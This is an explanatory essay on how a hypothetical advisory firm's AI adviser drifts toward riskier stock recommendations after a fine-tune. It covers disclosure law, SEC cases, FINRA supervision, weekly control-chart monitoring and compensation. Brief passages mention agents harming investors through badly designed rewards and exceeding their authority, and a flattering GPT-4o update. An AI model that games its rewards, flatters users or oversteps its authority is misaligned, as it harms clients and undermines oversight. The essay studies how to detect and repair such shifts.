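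Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that regulators consider definitive guidance impractical but argues that banks must still deal with the risks. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to withdraw recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, because they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks. The request mainly concerned cyber threats, but the same policies would protect a bank that had never checked its AI adviser's advice.

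The argument from speed is convincing for particular tests but much less so for general principles. Nobody could have written a lasting list of prompts for measuring a language model's attitude to risk. But the principle that someone independent should compare a new version with the old one before clients use it dates from 2011 and is still sound. The exclusion also conflicts with the OCC's later reasoning. In April the agencies defined the guidance's scope by technology, so it covers a modest statistical model but not a language model that advises thousands of clients. In November the OCC told examiners that risk may depend on consequences and human oversight "rather than the technical sophistication" of the system.

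Tarn Hill was never subject to any of these documents, but the change in guidance still affects the firm if it promised in its compliance manual to validate models "in line with bank guidance". Until April 2026, that phrase required the firm to validate material changes. If it now means SR 26-2, it requires nothing for a language model, so the compliance officer should replace the phrase with a requirement to compare the old and new advice.

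## Telling clients and regulators about the change

Whether Tarn Hill has to tell anyone that its AI adviser now recommends 65% in stocks instead of 52% depends partly on what the firm has already told clients in its brochure about how it chooses portfolios. Clients see this brochure but never the firm's compliance manual or test panel. An SEC-registered advisory firm writes the brochure as Part 2A of its registration form, Form ADV, and gives it to each client before or when they sign a contract. The firm also files it with the SEC, which posts it online.

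### What the forms require

The instructions for Form ADV require a firm to describe its methods of analysis and investment strategies in plain English, and to explain the material risks of each significant method or strategy. They don't require the firm to disclose typical stock allocations or the version of a model.

A firm must update the brochure every year, within 90 days of the end of its financial year. Between annual updates, it must amend the brochure promptly if anything in it becomes materially inaccurate. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to consider it important. A 13-point rise in the percentage of a portfolio held in stocks is almost certainly material, since a client with $100,000 would lose $5,200 more if stocks fell by 40%. A rise of 1.3 points would add only $520 to her loss, and a firm could reasonably call that immaterial.

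A firm can amend its brochure without telling clients straight away. Between annual updates, it must send them an amended brochure only if the amendment concerns disciplinary events. Other material changes can wait for the annual mailing, which is due within 120 days of the end of the financial year. If Tarn Hill's year ends on 31 December and it fine-tunes the model in early April, the mailing might not reach clients until the end of the following April, nearly 13 months later. According to the instructions, advisers, as fiduciaries, must still tell clients about material changes affecting the relationship even when no mailing is due, but the instructions set no deadline for doing so.

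Form CRS, a relationship summary limited to two pages for most advisers, has tighter deadlines. A firm must correct it within 30 days if it becomes materially inaccurate and tell clients about the correction within another 60. But it mostly covers services, fees, conflicts of interest and disciplinary history, so a shift in the recommended share of stocks would rarely make it inaccurate. Fully automated advisers are a partial exception. Because their clients have no human adviser to ask, they must publish answers online to the form's suggested client questions, including "How will you choose investments to recommend to me?" The answer to that question could become inaccurate when the model changes.

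European law is more direct for firms that manage portfolios. The detailed rules under MiFID II require such a firm to tell a client in advance what level of risk its decisions will reflect, and to notify her in good time of any material change to that information. A European firm that only gives advice doesn't have to state a level of risk in this way.

### The 2017 guidance on robo-advisers

In February 2017, the SEC announced a guidance update from its staff on automated advice (SEC, 2017). According to *SEC Division of Investment Management Issues Guidance Update for Robo-Advisers* (Anderson, Burns and colleagues, 2017), the update starts from the adviser's duty to disclose all material facts fully and fairly, and to take reasonable care not to mislead clients.

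The SEC staff suggested that firms describe the assumptions and limitations of the algorithm that manages a client's account. Their example, which Citibank repeats in a summary, is an algorithm based on modern portfolio theory, a method of choosing the mix of assets with the highest expected return for a given level of risk. The law firm Dechert's *SEC Staff Issues Guidance Update and Investor Bulletin on "Robo-Advisers"* (2017) reports that disclosures should also not be "buried or incomprehensible".

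*SEC Weighs In on Robo-Advisers' Disclosure, Suitability, and Compliance Obligations*, an analysis by another law firm, Morgan Lewis, says that advisory firms need to disclose only the algorithms that are material to their advice. A model that sets each client's share of stocks is clearly material, but a firm that changes the model's tone might not consider whether its brochure needs updating.

The guidance's section on compliance policies covers code changes. According to *SEC Issues Regulatory Compliance Guidance for Online Robo-Advisers*, by the compliance vendor COMPLY, the staff list steps that firms "may want to consider". These include testing the algorithm, monitoring it after release, overseeing any outside company that develops it, and telling clients about changes to the code "that may materially affect their portfolios". Seward & Kissel summarise the point about code changes in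 the same way.

This is the closest American guidance to a rule for Tarn Hill's case, but it is only a suggestion. The SEC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* (2026) states that staff statements have no legal force and create no new obligations. The word "code" also fits poorly, because Tarn Hill's fine-tune changed the model's weights, not its code, much as the changes at Two Sigma did. A sensible reader would include the weights, since the staff were concerned with the effect on portfolios.

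If a firm should consider telling clients about any change that "may" affect their portfolios, a literal reading covers every fine-tune of a model that sets allocations, even one whose effects nobody has checked. Few clients would keep reading such frequent notices. A firm that runs its test panel before each release can send notices only for the updates that changed the advice.

### Five cases against robo-advisers

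All five of these robo-advisers settled with the SEC without admitting or denying its findings.

| Firm | What it told clients | What happened | How long | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthfront (2018) | It would monitor every account for wash sales | It didn't, and wash sales occurred in at least 31% of accounts in its tax strategy | Over three years | $250,000 |
| Hedgeable (2018) | How its clients' returns compared with those of two rivals | It counted fewer than 4% of its accounts, which had above-average returns | 2016 to April 2017 | $80,000 |
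| Schwab (2022) | A disciplined method set the portfolios' cash | It preset the cash to meet revenue targets | March 2015 to November 2018 | $187 million |
| Betterment (2023) | Its software scanned accounts for tax losses | It scanned less often than before, and coding errors left some losses unused | 2016 to 2019 | $9 million |
| Ally Invest (2026) | Modern portfolio theory guided its portfolio management | It set 30% of each portfolio aside as cash, partly to replace lost fees | September 2019 to October 2022 | $500,000 |

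Wealthfront and Hedgeable were the first robo-advisers the SEC charged, according to its announcement of the settlements (SEC 2018), which is the source for both rows. Wealthfront offered tax-loss harvesting, in which a firm sells investments that have lost value so that the client can deduct the loss from taxable gains. If the client buys back nearly the same investment within 30 days, the sale becomes a wash sale and she can't yet deduct the loss. Hedgeable's case was about advertising and has the least to do with a model that has changed.

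Schwab's robo-adviser charged no advisory fee. It kept preset percentages of clients' money in cash, which an affiliate lent out at higher rates than it paid clients. According to the law firm Shearman's *SEC Brings Action Against Investment Advisers For Allegedly Misleading Robo-Adviser Clients*, the draft marketing materials mentioned both the fixed cash and the possible conflict of interest a few weeks before the launch. After two press articles criticised robo-advisers for holding so much cash, Schwab's executives had the drafts rewritten to suggest that an algorithm set the holdings. Schwab paid $187 million, made up of $52 million in repaid gains and a $135 million penalty. Manatt's *Ally Invest Settlement Signals Continued SEC Scrutiny of "No-Fee" Robo-Advisors* adds that in some markets the cash could reduce clients' returns by about as much as a typical advisory fee.

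Ally Invest's accounts worked in a similar way. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Ally Invest Advisors Inc* (2026), found that Ally concealed the conflict of interest behind the 30% in cash until August 2025, almost six years after it began offering the accounts. It also found that until October 2022 Ally told clients that its "portfolio management services are based on Modern Portfolio Theory", which was true of only the 70% in securities. Ally corrected this statement by limiting it to the invested part of the portfolio. Manatt notes that the SEC did not find that investors were harmed.

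All of these cases except Hedgeable's share the theory that the firm described one way of running the accounts and used another. The SEC only had to compare Ally's brochure with how Ally had chosen to hold 30% in cash, not prove that 30% was a bad amount. Such a case is much easier to bring than one about whether 57% in stocks suits a particular client.

Betterment's case is the closest to an accidental shift because it involved coding errors, whereas Schwab and Ally set their cash levels deliberately and made money from them. Betterment had also cut its scans from daily to every other day without disclosing it. More than 25,000 accounts lost about $4 million in potential tax benefits, or roughly $160 each. Clients were still relying on what the firm had told them before the software changed, as Tarn Hill's clients would be if its brochure described the old version.

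The SEC under Paul Atkins may be less interested in such a case. All but one of its actions for breach of fiduciary duty have relied on the duty to disclose conflicts of interest, according to the law firm Stradley Ronon's *SEC Settles Charges with Robo-Adviser for Disclosure-Based Breach of Fiduciary Duty*. Tarn Hill has no obvious conflict, because it charges the same 0.25% whether a client's money is in stocks or bonds. Stradley Ronon also advises firms to challenge examiners who allege a conflict without showing that it is material. But the SEC generally has five years to seek a penalty, so a later commission with other priorities could still bring a case over what happened in 2026.

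### Two brochures for Tarn Hill

Suppose Tarn Hill is choosing between two descriptions of its method. The precise one reads: "We set your share of stocks by Merton's rule. We assume that stocks will beat cash by 4% a year with a volatility of 16%, and we use a risk aversion of 3 for a client in the middle of our moderate range." The vague one reads: "Our AI tools personalise advice to your goals and circumstances."

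Anyone with a calculator can check a recommendation against the precise brochure. With these inputs the rule gives 52%, so a client in the middle of the range who is told to hold 65% can see that something is wrong without knowing what the old version recommended. She could not do this with the vague brochure, because it gives her nothing to calculate from.

| What the new version does | Precise brochure | Vague brochure |
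|---|---|---|
| Expects stocks to beat cash by 5%, and recommends 65% | Wrong about the forecast | Still true |
| Applies a risk aversion of 2.4, and recommends 65% | Wrong about risk aversion | Still true |
| Links "moderate" with a different standard portfolio, and recommends 65% | Wrong about the method | Still true |
| Becomes too cautious, and recommends 39% | Wrong | Still true |
| Gives every client the same portfolio | Wrong for most clients | False |

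Only the last change makes the vague brochure false, because it promises only personalisation. A client might also argue that "personalise" is misleading if the model relies almost entirely on her stated risk tolerance, as GPT-4o did in Ross and Lo's tests. That complaint would concern how the model uses her answers, and it would have been just as strong in March, before the advice became riskier.

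A precise brochure also guards against slow drift, because its stated assumptions are a fixed baseline that the engineers can't reset. If ten updates each raise the share of stocks by 1.3 points, the firm could call each one immaterial. But the test for amending a brochure is whether the text is still accurate, and by the fifth update the adviser recommends 58.5% in stocks while the brochure implies 52%.

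The precise brochure, however, may have been false from the beginning, even when the adviser recommended exactly 52%. A model can reach the same answer as Merton's rule without using the rule. Ally's statement was misleading even though its theory governed 70% of the portfolio, and at Tarn Hill the rule might govern none of it. The firm could fix this by having an ordinary program calculate the share of stocks and using the language model only to explain the result. Or it could describe the rule as a check: "We compare each recommendation with the result of this rule and review any that differs by more than five points." It would then have to do the check every time, since Wealthfront got into trouble for promising to monitor accounts and failing to do so.

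To correct the precise brochure after a shift, Tarn Hill needs answers to the separate questions about forecasts and gambles before it can state the cause. Until then, it can state the size of the change and admit that it doesn't know the reason. Replacing the 4% with 5% would make the arithmetic come out at 65% again, but if the fine-tune had actually lowered the model's risk aversion, the amended brochure would also be false, and the firm would have written the new error itself.

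### Whether full and fair disclosure reaches the vague brochure

On this comparison, a cautious lawyer would choose the vague brochure, and a firm that told its clients more would be easier to charge. The duty of full and fair disclosure is meant to prevent that. In *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), the Supreme Court held that an adviser who bought shares before recommending them could violate the Advisers Act by not disclosing the purchases, even without making a false statement. The SEC's finding about Ally's conflict of interest likewise concerned an omission. Tarn Hill therefore can't defend itself just by showing that every sentence in its brochure is true.

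The vague brochure is probably inadequate even before the model changes. It doesn't describe a method of analysis, and it mentions none of the risks of relying on a language model, such as advice that changes when a supplier updates its product. An examiner could object to those omissions in March, while the adviser is still at 52%.

But proving that a firm left out a material fact is harder than proving that it made a false statement. The examiner needs only the text of the precise brochure and one client's recommendation to show that the brochure is false. If the brochure is vague, the examiner has to discover that the advice changed, which requires the old model or its answers, and then argue that a reasonable client would have wanted to know. Tarn Hill could reply that advisers don't write to clients about every change of mind, but it would have to explain why a client wouldn't care that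 her recommended risk had risen by a quarter for reasons unrelated to her or the markets.

The duty therefore covers the vague brochure in law, but in practice it does much less to reveal the shift. A better brochure would describe what Tarn Hill does. It might state that a language model recommends the share of stocks without a written formula, that moderate clients usually get between 40% and 60%, and that the firm tests each new version on the same sample of clients and will notify them of any change above 2 points. Each of these statements can be checked, and none implies that the model follows a theory. After the fine-tune, most moderate clients' recommended share would fall outside the stated range, so the firm would clearly need to correct the brochure.

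### A shift that nobody has measured

If Tarn Hill hasn't compared the two versions, it can't tell clients that the advice has moved by 13 points. It can still warn them that updates may change how much risk the adviser recommends, because that is a known property of language models. This warning is accurate until the firm learns of a particular shift, but could mislead clients after that. The SEC's 2019 interpretation of advisers' duties criticizes firms for disclosing that they "may" have a conflict when they already have one, and the same reasoning should apply to a firm that writes "may change" about advice it knows has changed.

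Whether ignorance excuses the firm depends on which section of the Advisers Act the SEC uses. Section 206(2), the basis of the Ally order, forbids any practice that "operates as a fraud or deceit" on a client, and the SEC has to prove only negligence. A firm that didn't know about the shift could still be liable if a reasonably careful adviser would have found it before giving clients a brochure that no longer described the advice.

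Courts often judge care by weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it could prevent. The test panel costs very little to run, while the bolder advice could cost Tarn Hill's moderate clients an extra $20.8 million in a crash, so the firm would find it hard to argue that skipping the test was reasonable. Its best reply is that few other advisers run such a test. Common practice is evidence of what care requires, but a whole industry can be careless. Published experiments on accidental shifts in an AI's attitude to risk also weaken this argument each year.

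In the Ally order, the SEC also calls the violation "willful". It explains in a footnote that the word means only that the firm knew what it was doing, even if it didn't know it was breaking a rule. Tarn Hill knew that it was releasing a model and handing out a brochure, so an accidental shift could probably count as a willful violation of Section 206(2). A charge under Section 207, which covers willful omissions from Form ADV, would be harder to prove. In *The Robare Group v. SEC* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a finding of negligence under Section 206(2) but held that negligence alone could not support a charge under Section 207.

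Once the panel shows the 13-point rise, the firm can write a useful notice to clients, giving the dates the new version was in use, the kinds of client affected, the size of the change and its effect in a bad year. The notice could say, "From 6 April to 20 May, our adviser recommended about 13 percentage points more in stocks to moderate clients than it had before. We did not intend this change. In a year when stocks fall by 40%, it would add about $5,200 to the loss on $100,000." A sentence such as "we have enhanced our AI models" would be true but would not help a client decide what to do. The firm would also inform the SEC through the amended brochure, since advisers have no separate form for reporting a changed model.

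### What SEC examiners look for

The SEC's examiners publish a list of priorities for each fiscal year, which begins in October. The 2026 list included four checks on automated advice, according to ArentFox Schiff's *2026 SEC Examination Priorities for Investment Advisers*:

- whether the firm describes its technology fairly and accurately;
- whether its operations and controls match what it has told investors;
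- whether its investment decisions fit investors' profiles;
- whether its controls keep the advice consistent with its duties to investors, including older ones.

An examiner would find the shift as soon as she compared Tarn Hill's operations with its precise brochure. The same comparison with the vague brochure would show no mismatch, so she would have to rely on the checks of individual profiles and of the firm's controls.

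The SEC published its current list, for fiscal 2027, on 23 October 2026. Its areas of focus include advisers' recommendations, compliance programmes and emerging technologies such as AI (SEC, 2026). Almazora (2026), in *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*, reports that examiners will check whether a recommended product's volatility, time horizon and costs fit the client. They will also look at advisers that have changed their business models or taken on new types of client. Tarn Hill has done neither, so its fine-tune would not put it in that group.

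The SEC's exam priorities on AI have also shifted. Hunter (2026), in *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities*, cites the law firm Morrison Foerster's observation that the 2026 list stressed what firms claimed about their use of AI, while the 2027 list gives more weight to how firms defend themselves against AI-enabled threats, such as a deepfake of the chief executive's voice ordering a payment. An examiner with limited time may therefore ask more about such threats than about the brochure. But Hunter also reports that the examiners plan to use AI tools themselves, and software that reads every client file might find the rise in moderate clients' stock allocations even if the brochure doesn't mention it.

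Examiners are also asking how firms train and supervise staff who use AI, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (2026). A good answer from Tarn Hill would describe how it teaches its engineers that a change of tone can alter the advice and that the compliance officer has to compare the results with the brochure before release.

Examiners can refer what they find to the SEC's enforcement division. The SEC (2026) reported 348 enforcement actions for fiscal 2026, of which 235 were new cases and the rest followed from earlier rulings. It stressed the severity of misconduct and the size of investors' losses, and two-thirds of the new cases charged at least one individual. No one is obviously to blame for an accidental shift in an AI adviser's attitude to risk, but the SEC brought the Ally case in the same fiscal year against the firm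 alone and made no finding of harm.

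## Monitoring the adviser after release and repairing harm

Tests before release can't reveal later changes, such as an unannounced update from the supplier, so a firm also has to monitor the adviser while clients are using it. For American brokers, the main rule on this is FINRA's *3110. Supervision*, usually called Rule 3110. It does not bind Tarn Hill, which is a registered adviser, not a broker. Tarn Hill has to review its compliance policies once a year and monitor the portfolios of clients who pay a regular fee, but neither duty includes a list of weekly checks. Rule 3110 and FINRA's notes on AI are more specific, so Tarn Hill could usefully borrow from them.

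### What FINRA requires and what it suggests

Rule 3110 requires a broker to have a system for supervising its "associated persons", broadly the people who work in its securities business. A language model is not a person, but the broker's written procedures must also cover "the types of business in which it engages", so a broker that uses a model to recommend portfolios has to supervise that business too. A supervisor registered with FINRA must review the firm's securities transactions and record the review in writing. She would probably miss the shift in the model's attitude to risk if she reviewed April's trades one at a time.

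FINRA's advice on AI has a different status, since the generative AI section of its 2026 oversight report lists steps that firms "may want to consider". The report, released on 9 December 2025, was the first such report to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post by Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, describes six types of agent that brokers are exploring and says that it creates no new requirements. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) dates the post to 27 January. FINRA published its 2027 report on 7 December 2026. Almazora's *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (2026) reports that a quarter of FINRA's member firms now say they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

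| Subject | Required by Rule 3110 | Suggested for generative AI and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | Written, enforced and reasonably designed to achieve compliance | Formal approval of AI tools by business and technology experts |
| Checks on output | A registered supervisor reviews transactions | Monitor prompts and responses, with people checking for errors and bias |
| Records | Written evidence of reviews and inspections | Logs of prompts, outputs and agents' actions, and of which model version ran when |
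| Complaints | Capture, acknowledge and answer every written one | Nothing specific |
| Regular review | At least once a year | "Ongoing", with no interval |
| Stopping the system | Nothing specific | Clear authority to shut an agent down |

The suggestions may matter more than their wording implies. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) thinks FINRA expects at least some human oversight or adapted quality-control testing from a firm that wants to show its procedures are reasonably designed. Ignoring every suggestion would not itself break a rule, but the broker would need other evidence that its supervision worked.

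In its 2026 list of agent risks, FINRA comes closest to describing a shift in risk attitude when it warns that badly designed rewards could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors. Most of the other risks on the list concern agents that exceed their authority, mishandle data or leave no clear record. An adviser that recommends 65% instead of 52% has done none of these. According to Almazora, the 2027 report suggests giving agents no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. Tarn Hill could follow that suggestion if its adviser only makes recommendations, but a broker whose agent trades for customers could not.

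### A weekly run of the test panel

Tarn Hill already has a test panel from its first comparison of versions. It can keep using the panel after release:

1. Once a week, put the whole panel through the live adviser, by the same route that clients' requests take.
2. With every recommendation to a real client, record the date and the versions of the model, adapter and system prompt.
3. Add up the panel's weekly departures from its baseline on a cumulative-sum chart, a method from factory quality control.

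At the price Bakshi and colleagues paid for their requests, running a 200-client panel every week would cost about $22 a year.

The chart makes small, lasting shifts visible by adding them up. Each week, the firm works out

new sum = max(0, old sum + rise − allowance)

where the rise is the panel's average share of stocks that week minus the baseline. The allowance is a small amount that the firm subtracts so that chance variation doesn't build up, and the sum never goes below zero. The firm investigates when the sum exceeds a set alarm level. A second sum, which counts falls instead of rises, would reveal an adviser that has become too cautious.

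Suppose the panel's average varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points when nothing has changed. Tarn Hill sets the allowance at 0.5 and the alarm at 2.5. In the third week, the supplier's update raises the average by a lasting 1.5 points. Leaving out chance variation after the update, the chart looks like this:

| Week | Panel average | Rise over baseline of 50% | Rise minus allowance | Sum |
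|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.4% | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 49.7% | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 (update) | 51.5% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 51.5% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 51.5% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 (alarm) |

The alarm sounds in the third week of the change. If Tarn Hill had instead set the alarm to sound after any single week more than 2 points above the baseline, it would have taken about six weeks on average, because the rise would need another half-point from random variation. A 13-point shift would set off either alarm at once. The chart would also have caught Tarn Hill's ten small updates early. The first update, of 1.3 points, adds 0.8 a week to the chart and sets off the alarm in the fourth week. If the updates come about five weeks apart, that is before the second one arrives.

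The chart also helps to date a change. The sum has been above zero for three weeks, so the change probably began in week 3. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives a formula for the new average that adds the baseline, the allowance, and the sum divided by the number of weeks above zero. Here that is 50 + 0.5 + 3.0/3, or 51.5%.

According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the allowance is usually half the shift that the user wants to detect quickly, so an allowance of 0.5 suits a shift of one point. The chapter's example sets the allowance at half the noise and the alarm at five times the noise, which gives a false alarm about once in 465 readings, or nearly nine years of weekly runs. Tarn Hill's alarm is also five times its noise, but its allowance is equal to its noise, twice the level in the example. A standard approximation then gives about a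 thousand years between false alarms, if the noise follows a bell curve and the noise in one week doesn't affect the next.

In exchange, Tarn Hill detects very small shifts more slowly. A lasting rise of half a point only cancels the allowance, so an alarm would take most of a year and depend on chance. With the chapter's settings, the firm would detect the same rise in about ten weeks. The firm should also average several runs to set the baseline, because any error in the baseline is added to the sum every week.

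### What the weekly run can miss

If a supplier changes a model without changing its name, recommendations from before and after the change carry the same label in the version log, so the firm can't use the log to tell which clients got the old advice and which got the new. The panel may still reveal the change, but only if it reaches the same model as the clients do. A supplier that tries an update on some of its traffic first might send the panel to the old model and clients to the new one. A weekly run of the panel could also miss a short-lived change. OpenAI, for example, began to withdraw its flattering update to GPT-4o three days after releasing it. Running a tenth of the panel several times a day would shorten the gap between checks, though each result would be noisier.

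Because the chart tracks an average, a shift that affects only a few kinds of client can go undetected. Suppose 10 of the 200 clients on the panel are retired, and an update raises the recommended share of stocks by 13 points for them alone. The panel's average rises by 0.65 points, which adds 0.15 a week to the sum after the allowance is subtracted, so the alarm takes 17 weeks to sound. If only six clients were retired, the average would rise by 0.39 points, which is less than the allowance, and the alarm might never sound.

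The firm can keep a separate chart for each group that matters. An average over ten clients is noisier than one over 200, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points if chance affects each client independently. If the firm scales up the allowance and alarm level to match, the retired clients' chart would raise an alarm in the second week. Twenty such charts would produce twenty times as many false alarms as one, but still only about one every 50 years at Tarn Hill's settings. Choosing the groups in advance is harder. If the shift affects only clients who write excitedly about a rising stock, a chart for each age group won't isolate it.

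### Why complaints are a poor detector

A firm can't count on clients to notice a shift and complain, because they see little evidence of one. In a $100,000 portfolio, raising the share in stocks by 13 percentage points moves $13,000 out of bonds. If stocks then fall 30% and bonds stay flat, the client loses an extra $3,900. If stocks rise 20% instead, she gains an extra $2,600 and is unlikely to complain. On Tarn Hill's assumptions, with cash earning 3%, stocks lose money in only about one year in three.

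Even in the bad year, the client can't see the extra $3,900 she lost. Her statement shows a loss of $19,500, and she has no way of knowing that she would have lost $15,600 on the old version's advice. The crash will be in the news, so she has an obvious explanation for the whole loss.

Tarn Hill's complaints might fall after the fine-tune even as the advice becomes riskier, because the warmer tone could please clients who had found the adviser curt. An examiner who measured harm by the number of complaints would then wrongly conclude that harm had fallen.

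When complaints arrive, the firm has to compare them with its own records of the model before it blames the market. AXA Rosenberg wrongly blamed the market when clients complained about a real fault.

### AXA Rosenberg's scaling error

AXA Rosenberg was an American investment manager that used a computer model to manage money for institutions. One part of the model estimated how much each company was worth, another estimated risks, and a third, the optimiser, balanced value against risk to select a portfolio. The risks included "common factors", which affect many companies at once, such as trouble in a particular industry.

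In April 2007 the firm began using a new risk component. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), some parts of the component sent figures to the optimiser as decimals and others as percentages, and two programmers failed to make the optimiser convert them to the same scale. A risk of 5% written as 0.05, for example, would count for a hundredth of what it should. The optimiser therefore gave common factors far less weight than the firm intended. The error in effect made the model much less averse to one kind of risk, so the case is unusually close to Tarn Hill's.

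The firm's simulations before release missed the error, and nobody independent had checked the programmers' code. An employee found it in June 2009 because a newer version of the risk component gave unexpected results when compared with the existing one. He wanted to fix it immediately, but Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and the model's creator, told the staff who knew about it to keep quiet and wait for the next version, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011).

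| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2007 | The error goes into use |
| Late June 2009 | An employee finds it, and Rosenberg orders silence |
| July 2009 | The firm blames "market volatility" when a client asks about poor results |
| September to November 2009 | The firm corrects the code |
| Late November 2009 | An employee tells the chief executive |
| 31 March 2010 | The firm tells SEC examiners, on the day they arrive |
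| 15 April 2010 | The firm tells clients |

Before and after the error was discovered, clients complained that their portfolios held too much in certain industries, which the error partly explained. Their concerns led a team in London to test the model, and by August 2009 that team was close to finding the fault. But these clients were institutions that could analyse their own holdings, and by then the error had already lasted two years. Tarn Hill's retail clients would be much less likely to identify such a problem.

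The error hurt 608 of the 1,421 portfolios and cost them about $217 million. In February 2011 AXA Rosenberg agreed to repay that sum and to pay a $25 million penalty. That September, the SEC (2011) announced that Rosenberg himself had accepted a $2.5 million penalty and a lifetime ban from the securities industry. Neither the firm nor Rosenberg admitted or denied the findings.

Most of the case concerned the concealment, but the SEC also charged the company that built the model with violating the compliance rule, because it had not adequately controlled how staff developed, tested and changed the code. The SEC could have brought that charge even if the firm had told everyone about the error in June 2009. The firm had a written policy that required staff to tell senior managers about any breakdown in risk controls that had cost $25,000 or could cost $100,000, but those who knew of the error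 did not follow it. No one properly estimated the error's effect, so the people who concealed it did not know how much harm it had caused.

### Stopping the advice and finding the clients

When Tarn Hill's chart triggers an alarm, someone with authority should stop the new version without waiting for an explanation. If the firm still has the old version, it can switch back the same day. If the supplier has withdrawn the old version, then until it has a replacement the firm can cap recommendations at each client's loss limit or have a person check them. Engineers should first save the faulty version, its logs and its panel answers, since the firm will need them to work out how much each client lost.

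The firm then has to check that the rollback worked. The control-chart chapter describes restarting the sum at half the alarm level instead of zero, which makes the chart more sensitive after a repair. If Tarn Hill restarted the sum at 1.25 and the 1.5-point rise were still there, the alarm would sound in the second week instead of the third.

Rolling back the model doesn't help clients who have already bought the extra stocks. The firm can use the version log to list everyone the new version advised, and brokerage records to see which of them followed the advice. If the model's name never changed, the log won't show when the new version started, so the firm has to estimate the date from the chart and include clients advised in some weeks before it. A recommendation to sell the extra stocks is new advice, so it has to suit the client now, after allowing for trading costs and tax. It won't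 suit some clients whose circumstances have changed since they bought the stocks.

AXA Rosenberg hired an economics firm, Cornerstone Research, to calculate losses. For each month of the error, Cornerstone estimated a portfolio's extra exposure to the neglected risks and how that exposure had affected its return. It then assumed each month's effect stayed invested, and compared the result with what the client actually had at the end of the error period.

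Tarn Hill could do the same by tracking two portfolios for each client, the one the client held and the one the old version would have recommended. The new version ran from 6 April until the firm withdrew it on 20 May. Suppose a client began with $100,000, stocks fell 10% by the end of April and then rose 5% by 20 May, and bonds stayed flat.

| Client | With 65% in stocks | With 52% in stocks | Difference |
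|---|---|---|---|
| Advised on 6 April | $96,539 | $97,265 | −$726 |
| Advised at the end of April | $103,250 | $102,600 | +$650 |

The firm needs the old model or its saved answers to produce the second column of figures. Without them, it could only subtract an average rise from each recommendation, which would overpay some clients and underpay others. The firm should also choose the end date before calculating losses, because otherwise it might wait for a market recovery to erase them. The date on which each client learned of the error and could act on it is fairer than the date of the repair, because the client still held the riskier portfolio between those dates.

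Clients and regulators should hear about the problem while this work is under way. A first notice can give the dates and the size of the shift, and the amounts can follow. Finextra's *Axa Rosenberg discovers coding error in risk program* reported that AXA Rosenberg investigated internally for nearly three months before telling anyone outside, and conceded in a letter to clients that it had not reported the error in a "complete and timely manner". Candour can help the people involved. In 2012 the SEC decided not to charge one of the firm's senior executives because he had cooperated. Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead* suggests that brokers may soon find it easier to earn credit for cooperation from FINRA.

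### If the firm does not pay

How a client can get her $3,900 back depends partly on the kind of firm that advised her. A broker's customer can generally require the broker to arbitrate through FINRA. For a client of a registered adviser like Tarn Hill, the contract may send disputes to a private arbitrator or leave them to the courts. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that a client can sue under the Advisers Act to cancel the contract and recover fees, but not to recover investment losses. Tarn Hill's yearly fee on $100,000 is only $250, so to recover the full $3,900 she would need a claim under state law, such as negligence or breach of fiduciary duty.

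Her lawyer might argue that the firm failed to supervise its model. PIABA's *RIAs need to supervise too* (2025), an outline for lawyers who represent investors, covers how to frame such cases against advisers and how an expert should examine an adviser's supervisory system. It reprints Rule 3110, which binds only brokers, so Tarn Hill could face questions about a standard it never had to meet. Its weekly charts would be good evidence that it had supervised the model.

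The small size of each client's loss is a bigger obstacle than the law. Few lawyers would take a $3,900 case that needed an expert on language models. But Tarn Hill's moderate clients have $400 million with the firm, so 13 extra points and a 30% fall would cost them $15.6 million together. Insurance Journal's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (2011) reports that investors in AXA Rosenberg's funds, who sued over an error that affected them all, obtained $65 million nine months after the firm settled with the SEC. A group of Tarn Hill's clients could try the same, unless their contracts require each to arbitrate alone. Even if they won, the firm might be unable to pay, because $15.6 million is more than 15 years of the fees those clients pay, so the firm's insurance may matter more to them than its liability.

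In the UK, a retail client can take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, and its decision binds the firm if she accepts it. EU countries have their own out-of-court schemes. An ombudsman suits a $3,900 loss much better than a court does, but it usually acts only after a complaint, so the client still has to suspect that something went wrong. The FCA can also order firms to review past business and compensate people who never complained, which would include clients who had blamed their losses on the market.

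Claims against the model's supplier look harder. Tarn Hill could sue under its contract, but it would need to show that the supplier had promised stable behaviour, and such contracts often limit damages. It could at least use the panel's records to prove when the behaviour changed. A client has no contract with the supplier, and without one American courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses. AXA Rosenberg's clients were better placed because the company that built the model belonged to the same group and was itself a registered adviser, so the SEC could charge it directly and make it jointly responsible for the repayment.

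### Clients who gained

The client who came to Tarn Hill at the end of April is $650 richer because of the error. The firm has no good claim to that money, because she followed the advice in good faith and bore the risk, and the firm would have to argue that clients should pay for its mistake when it happens to make them money.

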